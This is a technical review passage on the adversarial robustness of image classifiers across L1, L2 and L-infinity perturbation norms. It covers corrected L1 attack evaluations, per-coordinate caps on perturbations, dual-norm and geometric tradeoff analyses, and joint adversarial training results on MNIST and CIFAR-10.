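The 81.2% comes from *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* by Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020). They trained a network against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 only, and reported robust accuracy of 49.7% in L-infinity, 61.6% in L2 at 0.5 and 81.2% in L1 at 12. They concluded that their method gave unusually good robustness to kinds of attack not used in training. After the correction, L1 is the network's weakest norm instead of its strongest. The size of the drop is approximate because the original network was not available. Croce and Hein retrained it, and their version matched the original's L-infinity accuracy but not its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

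The original results contained a warning sign. An ordinary network, with no adversarial training, kept 28.5% accuracy under Kim and colleagues' L1 attack at a budget of 7.84, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary network had scored 0.0% at that budget.

In a later version of their 2020 paper *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*, Xu, Li and Yang report that a standard L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 scored 54.9% against ordinary projected gradient descent in L1 and 54.8% against it in L2, so the network seemed about equally robust in both norms. Against SLIDE, it scored only 21.3% in L1. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh had already described the ordinary L1 version of projected gradient descent as highly inefficient.

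Ignoring the box therefore explains only part of the error. SLIDE uses the older projection, yet it alone accounts for 46 of the 52 points that Xu and colleagues' network lost. For Maini and colleagues' two networks, most of the drop came from the stronger attacks in L1-AutoAttack.

The errors were uneven enough to reverse a comparison. In the published figures, the L-infinity-trained network of Xu and colleagues is more robust in L1 than two networks trained on L1 attacks. After the correction, it is about 39 points less robust. Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, but it can be at most 46.5%, the corrected L1 accuracy.

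The choice of attack affected accuracy more than a moderate change of budget did. Reducing the L1 budget from 12 to 8 raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network by 13 points, while using the weak attack had raised it by 52. Even at a budget of 8, the networks trained on L-infinity were still far less accurate than those trained on L1.

Weak attacks also caused L1 training to fail. When Croce and Hein trained with ten steps of SLIDE, the network suddenly lost nearly all its robustness to L1-APGD partway through while still resisting SLIDE. They suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of coordinates, so the network learns to resist only those. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) likewise attributes such failures in L1 training to overfitting to sparse perturbations. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD avoided the collapse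 and gave 60.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. The L1 training of Maini and colleagues therefore probably failed because of the attack they used, not because L1 robustness is unattainable.

### A cap on every coordinate

The box limits each coordinate's change to 1. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, lowered that limit step by step. Their attacker must satisfy three conditions:

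‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε1, |δᵢ| ≤ c for every coordinate, and x + δ inside the box

This set is the intersection of an L1 ball, an L-infinity ball and the box of valid pixel values. The L-infinity radius c caps the change to each coordinate. A cap of 1 gives the ordinary L1 threat. The other caps were 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 brightness steps out of 255. A lower cap forces the attacker to spread the budget over more coordinates. Using all of an L1 budget of 4 takes at least 32 coordinates at a cap of 32/255 and at least 128 at 8/255.

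Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-L1 at each cap. FMN-L1 searches for the smallest L1 perturbation that changes the label. They attacked two ordinary networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with main L1 budgets of 4 on the two CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. They measured success as the share of correctly classified pictures whose label the attack changed. For each attack and network, they selected the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate without a cap. They also tested four adversarially trained networks with L1-APGD and SLIDE. The table gives the selected caps in brightness steps.

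| Dataset and network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, L1-trained ResNet-18 | 32 | 64 | |
| CIFAR-10, MSD-trained ResNet-18 | 64 | 64 | |
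| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained XCiT-S12 | No cap | 64 | |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained XCiT-S12 | No cap | 4 | |

In all 18 settings with ordinary networks, a cap of 32/255 or less met the selection rule, which required the attacks to keep at least 95% of their success. They kept a median of 97%, and the largest change to a coordinate fell by a median of 80%. Because of the selection rule, the 97% is less informative than the caps.

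The attacks had to search within the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues instead ran an uncapped attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and then clipped its perturbations to 16/255, success was 45 points lower for L1-APGD and 88 points lower for FMN-L1. On the same network, the largest change in a typical L1-APGD perturbation was 0.06 with the cap and 0.31 without it. The perturbations compared had the same L1 norm, so the capped attacks did not work simply by using less of the budget.

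In one of their checks, L1-APGD succeeded against the same ResNet-18 on 95.6% of pictures without an L-infinity cap and on 86.5% with a cap of 8/255. About nine-tenths of its success is therefore possible within the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. None of the L1 perturbations in Croce and Hein's 2019 experiments lay inside the L-infinity ball, but this doesn't show that successful L1 perturbations have to lie outside it.

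### Does L-infinity training leave the tips exposed?

L1-APGD needed the uncapped setting only on the two L-infinity-trained XCiT transformers. This suggests that L-infinity training protects the region the two balls share but leaves the tips of the L1 ball unprotected. Inside the box, these tips are the perturbations that change a few coordinates by a large amount. If a network withstands every L-infinity perturbation of size c on a picture, no L1 attack capped at c can succeed on it, but an uncapped attack still might.

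A linear classifier shows why this could happen. If we ignore the box, a capped L1 attack lowers the classifier's score by the budget ε1 times the average of the ε1/c largest absolute weights. The cap weakens the attack only slightly if many weights are about as large as the largest one. L-infinity training penalises the sum of the absolute weights rather than the largest one, so a few large weights may remain. The cap then prevents the attacker from concentrating the budget on those weights, which makes the attack much weaker.

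A cap of 4/255 did not reduce SLIDE's success on the ImageNet XCiT, which appears to contradict this reading but is weak evidence about whether the tips are exposed. SLIDE fooled the network on only 44 of the 731 correctly classified pictures (6.0%), while L1-APGD fooled it on 152 (20.8%). Shirian and colleagues kept SLIDE's rule of changing 1% of the coordinates, about 1,505 on ImageNet, whereas Croce and Hein had tuned the share down to 0.1% for that dataset. A budget of 20 spread evenly over 1,505 coordinates changes each by only 3.4/255, which is already less than the cap. SLIDE therefore probably never found most of the concentrated perturbations that L1-APGD used.

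SLIDE's capped and uncapped runs also differ in their projection. The uncapped runs use SLIDE's original projection, while the capped runs use the exact one, which tends to make the attack stronger. This difference could partly hide how much the cap weakens the attack.

The L1-APGD result is more solid, but it doesn't show how large the changes have to be. Shirian and colleagues tested no cap between 64/255 and 1, so a cap of 100/255 might have been enough. The result doesn't depend on the exact 95% requirement, because both XCiT networks still needed the uncapped setting with a 90% requirement. On ImageNet, L1-APGD therefore lost at least 16 of its 152 successes at every cap tested.

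These results are somewhat uncertain because L1-APGD can miss perturbations that would succeed. On the ordinary ImageNet transformer, ViT-B/16, it succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many that would have worked. Such misses make caps look harmless, so they can't explain why attacks on the XCiT networks needed the uncapped setting, though a poor search under the cap could.

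It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from L-infinity training. Both L-infinity-trained networks were XCiTs, and the study included neither an ordinary XCiT nor an L-infinity-trained ResNet for comparison. The L1-trained and MSD-trained networks also needed higher caps than most ordinary networks, so adversarial training in general may make L1 attacks depend more on large changes.

Shirian and colleagues selected the caps in the table at an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, a third of the usual 12, and 20 on ImageNet, less than a twelfth of the 255 that Croce and Hein used in 2022. When Shirian's group doubled the budget on ordinary networks, the selected cap fell in 10 of the 18 settings and rose in none. If L-infinity-trained networks behave the same way, L1 attacks at the usual budgets may rely less on the tips than these results suggest.

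## Decision boundaries that suit one norm and not another

A classifier that relies on a few coordinates is hard to fool with small changes spread over the whole picture, but large changes to those few coordinates fool it easily. The reverse is true of a classifier that relies on thousands of coordinates. L-infinity training therefore favours a different decision boundary from L1 training, which may be why it leaves a classifier vulnerable to perturbations at the tips of the L1 ball. The perturbation budgets determine whether a classifier has to lose robustness in one norm to gain it in the other.

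### Linear classifiers and dual norms

A linear classifier picks the label from the sign of a score, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest change that a perturbation of Lp norm 1 can cause is the *dual norm* of w. It equals the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest perturbation that flips the label therefore has size

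|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

A linear classifier's distance from an input to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight for L1 distance, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for L2, and the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) explains that the most robust linear classifier for a given norm is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm among those that separate the data by a fixed margin. L-infinity robustness calls for a small sum of absolute weights, which a classifier can achieve by using only the most informative coordinates. L1 robustness calls for a small largest absolute weight, which favours using as many coordinates as possible.

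An example picture has 3,072 coordinates. One strong coordinate is 0.6 on the correct side of its threshold, and each of the other 3,071 is 0.02 on the correct side of its own. The table gives the smallest perturbation that flips the label under each of three linear classifiers.

| Coordinates used | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong one only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The 3,071 weak ones, equally weighted | 61.4 | 1.11 | 0.020 |
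| All, with 100 times the weight on the strong one | 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.038 |

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, all three classifiers withstand the L2 attack, but none withstands both the L-infinity and L1 attacks. Changing the relative weight of the strong coordinate doesn't help, because a classifier withstands the L-infinity attack only if that weight is more than 61 times the weight of a weak coordinate, and the L1 attack only if it is less than 5.4 times.

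The conflict disappears at some other budgets. With an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which some studies use alongside the same L2 and L1 budgets, the classifier that uses only the weak coordinates withstands all three attacks. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L1 budget below 1.6, a suitable mixture withstands all three.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that, for any single linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the budget. But the scaling factor depends on the classifier, so no single conversion between norms works for both classifiers here. An L-infinity budget is as hard as an L1 budget of the same size for the classifier that uses only the strong coordinate, and as hard as an L1 budget 3,071 times larger for the one that uses only the weak coordinates. If the boundary is curved, even one classifier may have no fixed conversion.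 Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola and found that the points' L1 and L-infinity distances from it varied.

### How the best classifier changes with the budget

Real classes contain many pictures, and random variation makes each weak coordinate unreliable on its own. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the best possible classifier for two equally common classes that vary around opposite centres, μ and −μ, with the same Gaussian noise. This classifier is linear for any norm and budget. The attacker does best by shifting every picture in the first class by −z and every picture in the second by z, where z is chosen to bring the two centres as close together as the budget allows. If the noise is equal and independent in all coordinates, the best weights are proportional to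 μ − z.

An L-infinity attacker with budget ε∞ can shrink every coordinate of μ by up to ε∞, which removes all coordinates smaller than ε∞. An L1 attacker reduces the largest coordinates to a common ceiling and leaves the rest unchanged. An L2 attacker shrinks all coordinates by the same factor, so the best weights don't depend on the budget.

If μ has one coordinate of 0.6 and 3,071 of 0.02, as in the example above, the best weights are as follows.

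| Attack | Weight of the strong coordinate relative to a weak one |
|---|---|
| None, or L2 at any budget below 1.26 | 30 |
| L-infinity, 0.01 | 59 |
| L-infinity, 0.02 to 0.6 | Weak coordinates not used |
| L1, 0.3 | 15 |
| L1, 0.58 to 62 | 1 |

The best classifier is the same for all three norms at a budget of zero, but the best classifiers differ more as the budgets grow. Once the L-infinity budget reaches 0.02, the best classifier for that norm uses only the strongest coordinate, while the best classifier for L1 treats all coordinates alike once its budget reaches 0.58. The optimisation algorithm and network design can add to the mismatch, because each tends towards particular solutions. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) reports that this tendency affected robustness more as the perturbations grew, in both linear models and deep networks.

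Two norms can also share a best classifier. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) includes a Gaussian task in which the best L2 classifier uses only one coordinate. At the same radius, the L-infinity ball contains the L2 ball, so no classifier can do better in L-infinity than in L2. This classifier does equally well in both because an L-infinity attacker gains nothing from changing the unused coordinates. It is therefore also the best classifier in L-infinity. The proof requires equal radii, but the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 16 times the L-infinity budget.

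### Two spheres and the reach of a boundary

When classes are curved, a decision boundary can also suit one norm and not another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat each class as a surface and define the *reach* of a decision boundary in a given norm as the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary. A classifier with the right labels on both sides withstands every perturbation smaller than the reach. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two boundaries, one equidistant from the two classes in L2 and the other equidistant in L-infinity.

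In their example, the classes are two spheres with the same centre and radii r₁ < r₂. The L2 boundary is a third sphere halfway between them, with an L2 reach of (r₂ − r₁)/2. To find a point on the L-infinity boundary, place a cube with half-width Δ on top of the inner sphere, touching it at the "north pole", and enlarge the cube until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then at an L-infinity distance of Δ from both spheres. An upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and one of r₁ + 2Δ, so

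(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

Δ = [ −2r₁ + √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²)) ] / (d + 3)

For large d, Δ is proportional to 1/√d. The centre of the cube lies directly above the north pole, so its L2 distance from the inner sphere is also Δ. An L2 attacker starting at the pole therefore needs a perturbation of only Δ to reach the L-infinity boundary. The table shows the result for radii of 1 and 3.

| Coordinates | L2 reach of the L2 boundary | L2 reach of the L-infinity boundary, at most | L-infinity reach of either boundary |
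|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.018 |

For Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the last column contradicts their conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. To get from either sphere to the L2 boundary, an attacker must cover a Euclidean distance of at least 1, which takes an L-infinity change of at least 1/√d. No boundary can have a larger L-infinity reach, because two points in the same diagonal direction, one on each sphere, are only 2/√d apart in L-infinity, so any boundary between them comes within 1/√d of one of them. The L2 boundary therefore has the largest possible reach in both norms. The theorem proves that a classifier can have the best L-infinity reach and still be weak in L2, but not that L-infinity robustness requires this weakness.

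With 3,072 coordinates, the two norms don't conflict up to an L-infinity budget of 0.018. Above that, no classifier can protect every point, and the boundaries differ in which points they protect. A typical point on the outer sphere has an L-infinity distance of about 0.025 to the L2 boundary and at least 0.031 to the L-infinity boundary. At budgets between 0.025 and 0.031, the L-infinity boundary therefore protects more of the outer class, but it is much less robust in L2.

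To check the 1/√d decline, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained small networks on the two spheres with a certified L-infinity method and attacked them in L2. As the dimension increased, smaller L2 perturbations succeeded, as predicted. This confirms that L-infinity training can lead to a boundary that is weak in L2. It doesn't establish whether the networks could have had the same L-infinity robustness without that weakness.

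Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also apply the argument to MNIST, where Schott and colleagues had found that Mądry's L-infinity-trained network kept only 35% accuracy in L2 and had described it as overfitted to L-infinity. They reply that the network did exactly what it was trained to do, and they see the same tradeoff in the classifiers of Schott and colleagues, one of which scored 80% in L2 and 8% in L-infinity. But those scores are for budgets of 1.5 in L2 and 0.3 in L-infinity, and robustness at an L2 radius of 1.5 guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to 0.054 on MNIST. The L-infinity budget is almost six times that radius, so the low score could occur without a conflict between the norms.

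### The budgets at which two norms exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on mutually exclusive perturbations is stronger because it covers every classifier. In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak coordinates has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. The coordinates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

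The proof of exclusivity uses ε1 = 2 and ε∞ = 2η. The L1 attacker uses its whole budget to move the strong coordinate x₀ from 1 to −1 or back. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 2η, which changes its mean from yη to −yη. In a class +1 example after the L-infinity attack and a class −1 example after the L1 attack, the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak ones point to −1, with the same probabilities. Any classifier that gets one kind right gets the other wrong, so its accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100% and average 50%. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower that average.

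The conflict disappears if the L1 budget is below 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ keeps its full accuracy of p₀ against both attacks, because neither can move x₀ past zero.

A slightly more elaborate rule works for L1 budgets up to almost 2. It uses the sign of x₀ if the size of x₀ is at least 1 − 2η, and otherwise uses the sign of the sum of the weak coordinates. The L-infinity attacker can't push the size of x₀ below that threshold. An L1 attacker with a budget below 2 − 2η can, but can't push x₀ far enough to reach the threshold with the wrong sign, and has too little budget left to change the sum much. The table shows what is possible with 3,072 weak coordinates and two values that Tramèr and Boneh use elsewhere in the paper, α = 2 and p₀ = 97.7%.

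| L1 budget | L-infinity budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.072 (2η) | 97.7% against both attacks, using x₀ alone |
| Below 1.93 | 0.072 (2η) | About 95% against the union, using the rule above |
| 2 | 0.072 (2η) | At most 50%, averaged over the two attacks |
| 3 | 0.054 (1.5η) | At least 65% against the union |

Raising the L1 budget by 4%, from just under 1.93 to 2, makes a nearly solvable task hopeless. The change is abrupt because x₀ has only two possible values, so any value in between reveals an L1 attack. The last row comes from a second theorem of Tramèr and Boneh. Reducing the L-infinity budget by a quarter makes the two kinds of robustness compatible, even though the L1 budget is 50% larger. Their classifier limits the influence of x₀ by using only its sign, so an L1 attacker gains nothing by pushing x₀ beyond zero.

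### From synthetic tasks to pictures

Synthetic tasks can prove that a conflict is possible and identify its cause, such as a label that depends on one strong coordinate and many weak ones. The budgets at which the conflict appears depend on numbers chosen for the task, such as the gap between the spheres or the value of η, so they can't be applied to real images. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data. In a photograph, for example, one colour value of one pixel is unlikely to predict the label correctly 97.7% of the time.

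Bhagoji and colleagues developed a way to compute the smallest error that any classifier could have under attack on a set of actual pictures. If an attacker can turn two pictures from different classes into the same picture, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. With an L2 budget of ε2, the attacker can do this when the two are at most 2ε2 apart. Matching as many such pairs as possible, without using any picture twice, gives the smallest error. They used 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In L-infinity, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest.

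In L2, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging above a budget of 1.5, well below the budget at which the geometry makes robustness impossible. On MNIST, training still converged at 3.8, even though the best possible classifier falls to chance at a much smaller budget there than on CIFAR-10. Poor accuracy at a large budget can therefore reflect the limits of training, even when the images allow a robust classifier.

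The longest valid perturbation within the standard CIFAR-10 budgets has an L2 norm of 3.46, so a classifier that is robust at that L2 radius would withstand all three attacks. The best classifier's accuracy falls to chance only at a larger L2 radius, so robustness to L1 attacks and robustness to L-infinity attacks very probably don't exclude each other completely on these images.

A partial conflict remains possible. The calculation covers only the sampled pictures, and it allows classifiers that no known training method would find.

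### Perturbations that share directions after training

Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, found evidence that adversarial training in one norm makes attacks in different norms point in more similar directions. They suspected that these directions differ more when the decision boundary near a picture is strongly curved than when it is nearly flat. Earlier work had found that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

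They compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained against L-infinity perturbations with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. For each network, they collected L2 perturbations for the whole dataset and extracted the main directions in which these varied, in order of importance. They then measured how far L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations extended along each direction. On the normally trained network, the L1 and L-infinity perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. On the TRADES network, all three kinds were concentrated in the top 250 directions, beyond which the average squared extent fell below a tenth of its maximum.

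Shared directions may help explain why L-infinity training protects against L2 perturbations far larger than the guaranteed 0.031. If the attacks exploit the same few hundred directions, learning to resist one attack should help against the others. But the accuracies Patil and colleagues report show that sharing directions isn't enough for robustness to carry over.

| Network | L-infinity, 0.031 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
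|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training | 48.8% | 62.3% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity training with TRADES | 50.2% | 59.6% | 19.8% |
| TRADES with SNAP | 45.2% | 66.9% | 46.6% |
| L2 training | 28.8% | 67.3% | 31.8% |

For the TRADES network, all three kinds of perturbation lie in the same 250 directions, yet its L1 accuracy is 40 points below its L2 accuracy. The L1 figures may also be too high because they come from projected gradient descent alone.

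Even a flat boundary can produce this pattern. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,062 weights of 1 and ten of 20, and a picture lies exactly 8/255 from its boundary in L-infinity. By the dual-norm formula, the L2 distance is 1.22, more than twice the usual budget. The L1 distance depends only on the largest weights and is 5.1, less than half the usual budget. An attacker can cross the boundary by changing six of the ten heavily weighted coordinates.

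SNAP, Patil and colleagues' method, adds random noise to each picture, with the strongest noise in the coordinates that L2 attacks change most. It reduced the shared directions from 250 to 130 and raised L1 accuracy by 27 points. The first change may not have caused the second, because accuracy also depended heavily on the type of noise. With ordinary L-infinity training, L1 accuracy was 28.6% with uniform noise, 34.6% with Gaussian noise and 40.1% with Laplace noise, all at the same average squared length. Laplace noise produces the most extreme values of the three, so it may have trained the network to tolerate large changes in single coordinates.

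On ImageNet, an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 scored 47.8% in L-infinity, 19.9% in L2 and 14.8% in L1. Patil and colleagues say they chose the budgets, 2/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 72 for L1, to bring out the contrast between the norms. The L2 budget is 66% of the L2 norm of a corner of the L-infinity ball, compared with 29% for the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, so the low L2 score is partly due to that choice.

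## The same norms at small and at large budgets

Two studies from spring 2019 trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the same norms and got very different results. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained only on L-infinity attacks had almost no robustness to the union of the norms, and that joint training, which uses attacks in several norms, helped a great deal. In Croce and Hein's *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, which used much smaller budgets, L-infinity training did about as well as joint training on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks and better training methods have since superseded both sets of results, but they are an early case in which the size of the budgets may have determined whether the norms seemed to conflict.

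The last two columns of the table give the number of coordinates that an L2 or L1 attacker can change by the full L-infinity budget.

| Dataset | Study | Budget triple | L2 attacker | L1 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Tramèr and Boneh | (0.3, 2, 10) | 44 | 33 |
| MNIST | Croce and Hein | (0.1, 0.3, 1) | 9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tramèr and Boneh | (4/255, no L2, 7.84) | | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Croce and Hein | (2/255, 0.1, 2) | 162 | 255 |

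On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's budgets are 3 times as large as the small budgets in L-infinity, nearly 7 times as large in L2 and 10 times as large in L1. Because the L2 and L1 budgets increase by larger factors than the L-infinity budget, much more of the L2 and L1 balls lies outside the L-infinity ball at the large budgets.

### Large budgets

For MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used the same small convolutional network as Mądry and colleagues. They trained it against attacks in one norm at a time, then against several norms jointly, using either all the adversarial images (AVG) or only the most damaging one (MAX). The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

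| Training | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| AVG | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| MAX | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

L-infinity training gave nearly the same L2 and L1 accuracy as ordinary training. L1 and L2 training each improved accuracy against the other norm but not against L-infinity.

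Tramèr and Boneh compare joint training with a ceiling that assumes no tradeoff. If a single network matched the specialist in every norm, and its failures in different norms fell on the same images as far as possible, its union accuracy would equal the weakest specialist's score, which is 71.8% here. MAX falls 19 points short of this ceiling.

On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide ResNet, a much larger network, on L-infinity and L1 attacks only.

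| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 7.84 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The ceiling is 66.2%, so MAX falls only 5 points short. Training on L1 alone reached 53.1%, so most of the gain over L-infinity training came from adding L1 attacks rather than from combining the two norms. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and their shortfall appeared only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

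They regard the shortfall as a form of the tradeoff in their exclusivity theorem, though 5 points is far from exclusion. The training method also contributed to the shortfall. Maini and colleagues trained a similar wide ResNet at the same budgets with MSD, which picks the most damaging norm at every step of the attack. Their network reached 63.2%, within 3 points of the ceiling.

### Thresholding filters on MNIST

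The MNIST results have a complication that is specific to the dataset. Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of the L-infinity-trained network and found that all but three of its filters had very small weights. Each of the three had a single large weight, so it responded to one pixel at a time. With x as the pixel's value and α as a positive number, these filters compute one of two functions:

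max(0, α · (x − 0.3)) or max(0, α · (x − 0.7))

The first function is zero for inputs up to 0.3, so it removes an L-infinity attack on black pixels. A white pixel stays at 0.7 or above under the same attack, so the filter still registers it as bright.

The thresholds, 0.3 and 1 − 0.3, match the budget, but they also depend on the pictures. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and an attack cannot move those pixels into the gap between 0.3 and 0.7. The colour values in a photograph fill the whole range, so thresholding cannot separate a coordinate of 0.50 that an attacker raised to 0.53 from one that was originally 0.53.

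An attacker with an L1 budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, which gets 7 of the 10 units of added brightness past a threshold of 0.3. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can get at most about 3.3 units past it, by raising 11 black pixels to 0.6. If a network trained at Croce and Hein's smaller L-infinity budget learned the same kind of filter with a threshold of 0.1, attackers with their L1 and L2 budgets could get only 0.9 and 0.2 units past it, so the same defence would let through far less at the small budgets.

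The filters also mask gradients, because their output is constant below the threshold. Tramèr and Boneh detected this by adding attacks that use only the network's decisions. The table gives the accuracy of their MNIST networks under each attack.

| Training | L2, projected gradient descent | L2, Boundary Attack (no gradients) | L1, SLIDE | L1, Pointwise Attack (no gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
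| L-infinity | 78.1% | 14.0% | 66.9% | 15.0% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 89.7% |
| MAX | 75.7% | 59.7% | 72.1% | 69.6% |

When projected gradient descent is the only attack used, the L-infinity-trained network appears more robust in L2 than the network trained for L2. Learning the filters could thus have lowered the L2-trained network's training loss further, but training reached a solution whose robustness held up against the other attacks.

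The jointly trained networks did learn the filters. The strongest gradient-based L2 attack on the MAX network, by Carlini and Wagner, left it with 71.8% accuracy, the same as the L2 specialist's accuracy under all attacks. Without the Boundary Attack, an evaluator could have concluded that joint training hardly reduced L2 robustness, but all the attacks together reduced the MAX network's accuracy to 56.0%. There was no sign of this problem on CIFAR-10. The Pointwise Attack was the weakest of the three L1 attacks there and left the L-infinity-trained network with 52.7% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack left it with 17.6%.

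Maini and colleagues found the same single-weight filters in their L-infinity-trained MNIST network but not in their L1- or L2-trained ones. Networks trained with MAX or AVG also learned them, regardless of the L-infinity attack's step size. To get usable results, they stopped MAX training after four epochs and gave it more L1 restarts, and they raised the L1 training radius for AVG from 10 to 12. They found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and the amount of gradient masking, so counting them can't replace a gradient-free attack.

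### How the MNIST scores fell under later attacks

Maini and colleagues measured their MSD network's accuracy in the union at 65.2% when they imitated Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation, and at 58.4% when they used more attacks and ten random restarts. They attribute the drop largely to these two changes, and report that the restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their networks. In 2022, Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on the networks Maini and colleagues released.

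| Network | Union accuracy, Maini and colleagues | Union accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| MAX | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 48.7% |

Most of the drop was in L1, where the MAX network fell from 52.6% to 25.6%. Tramèr and Boneh's 52.4% for their own MAX network may be too high for the same reason.

The tradeoff remained under the stronger attacks. The best network in the 2022 study reached 57.5% in the union, while the weakest specialist averaged 70.7%. L-infinity training alone gave 4.2% in the union, close to the 6.8% from 2019. At these budgets, joint training is clearly better than L-infinity training, by 16 to 53 points depending on the method.

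### Small budgets

Croce and Hein (2019) used one small network design for all four datasets, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units. They mainly studied certification, where only their own method, MMR-Universal, did well on every dataset, but they also attacked every network. For joint training, they used MAX with all three norms. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

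| Dataset | L-infinity training, unaltered | L-infinity training, union | Joint training, unaltered | Joint training, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.5% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| German traffic signs | 6.8% | 64.0% | 8.8% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.1% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 57.1% |

Joint training helped only on the traffic signs. The errors of the L-infinity-trained networks in each norm suggest why.

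| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.4% | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| German traffic signs | 31.7% | 24.9% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.5% | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On three datasets, L-infinity attacks remained the most damaging even after L-infinity training. The union of attacks was therefore hardly more difficult than L-infinity alone, and training on attacks in the other norms could help little. On the traffic signs, L1 attacks did twice as much damage as L-infinity attacks, so training on them could help a lot. Tramèr and Boneh's results follow the traffic-sign pattern on both of their datasets, because attacks within their L1 budgets (and, on MNIST, their L2 budget) fooled the L-infinity-trained networks on most pictures.

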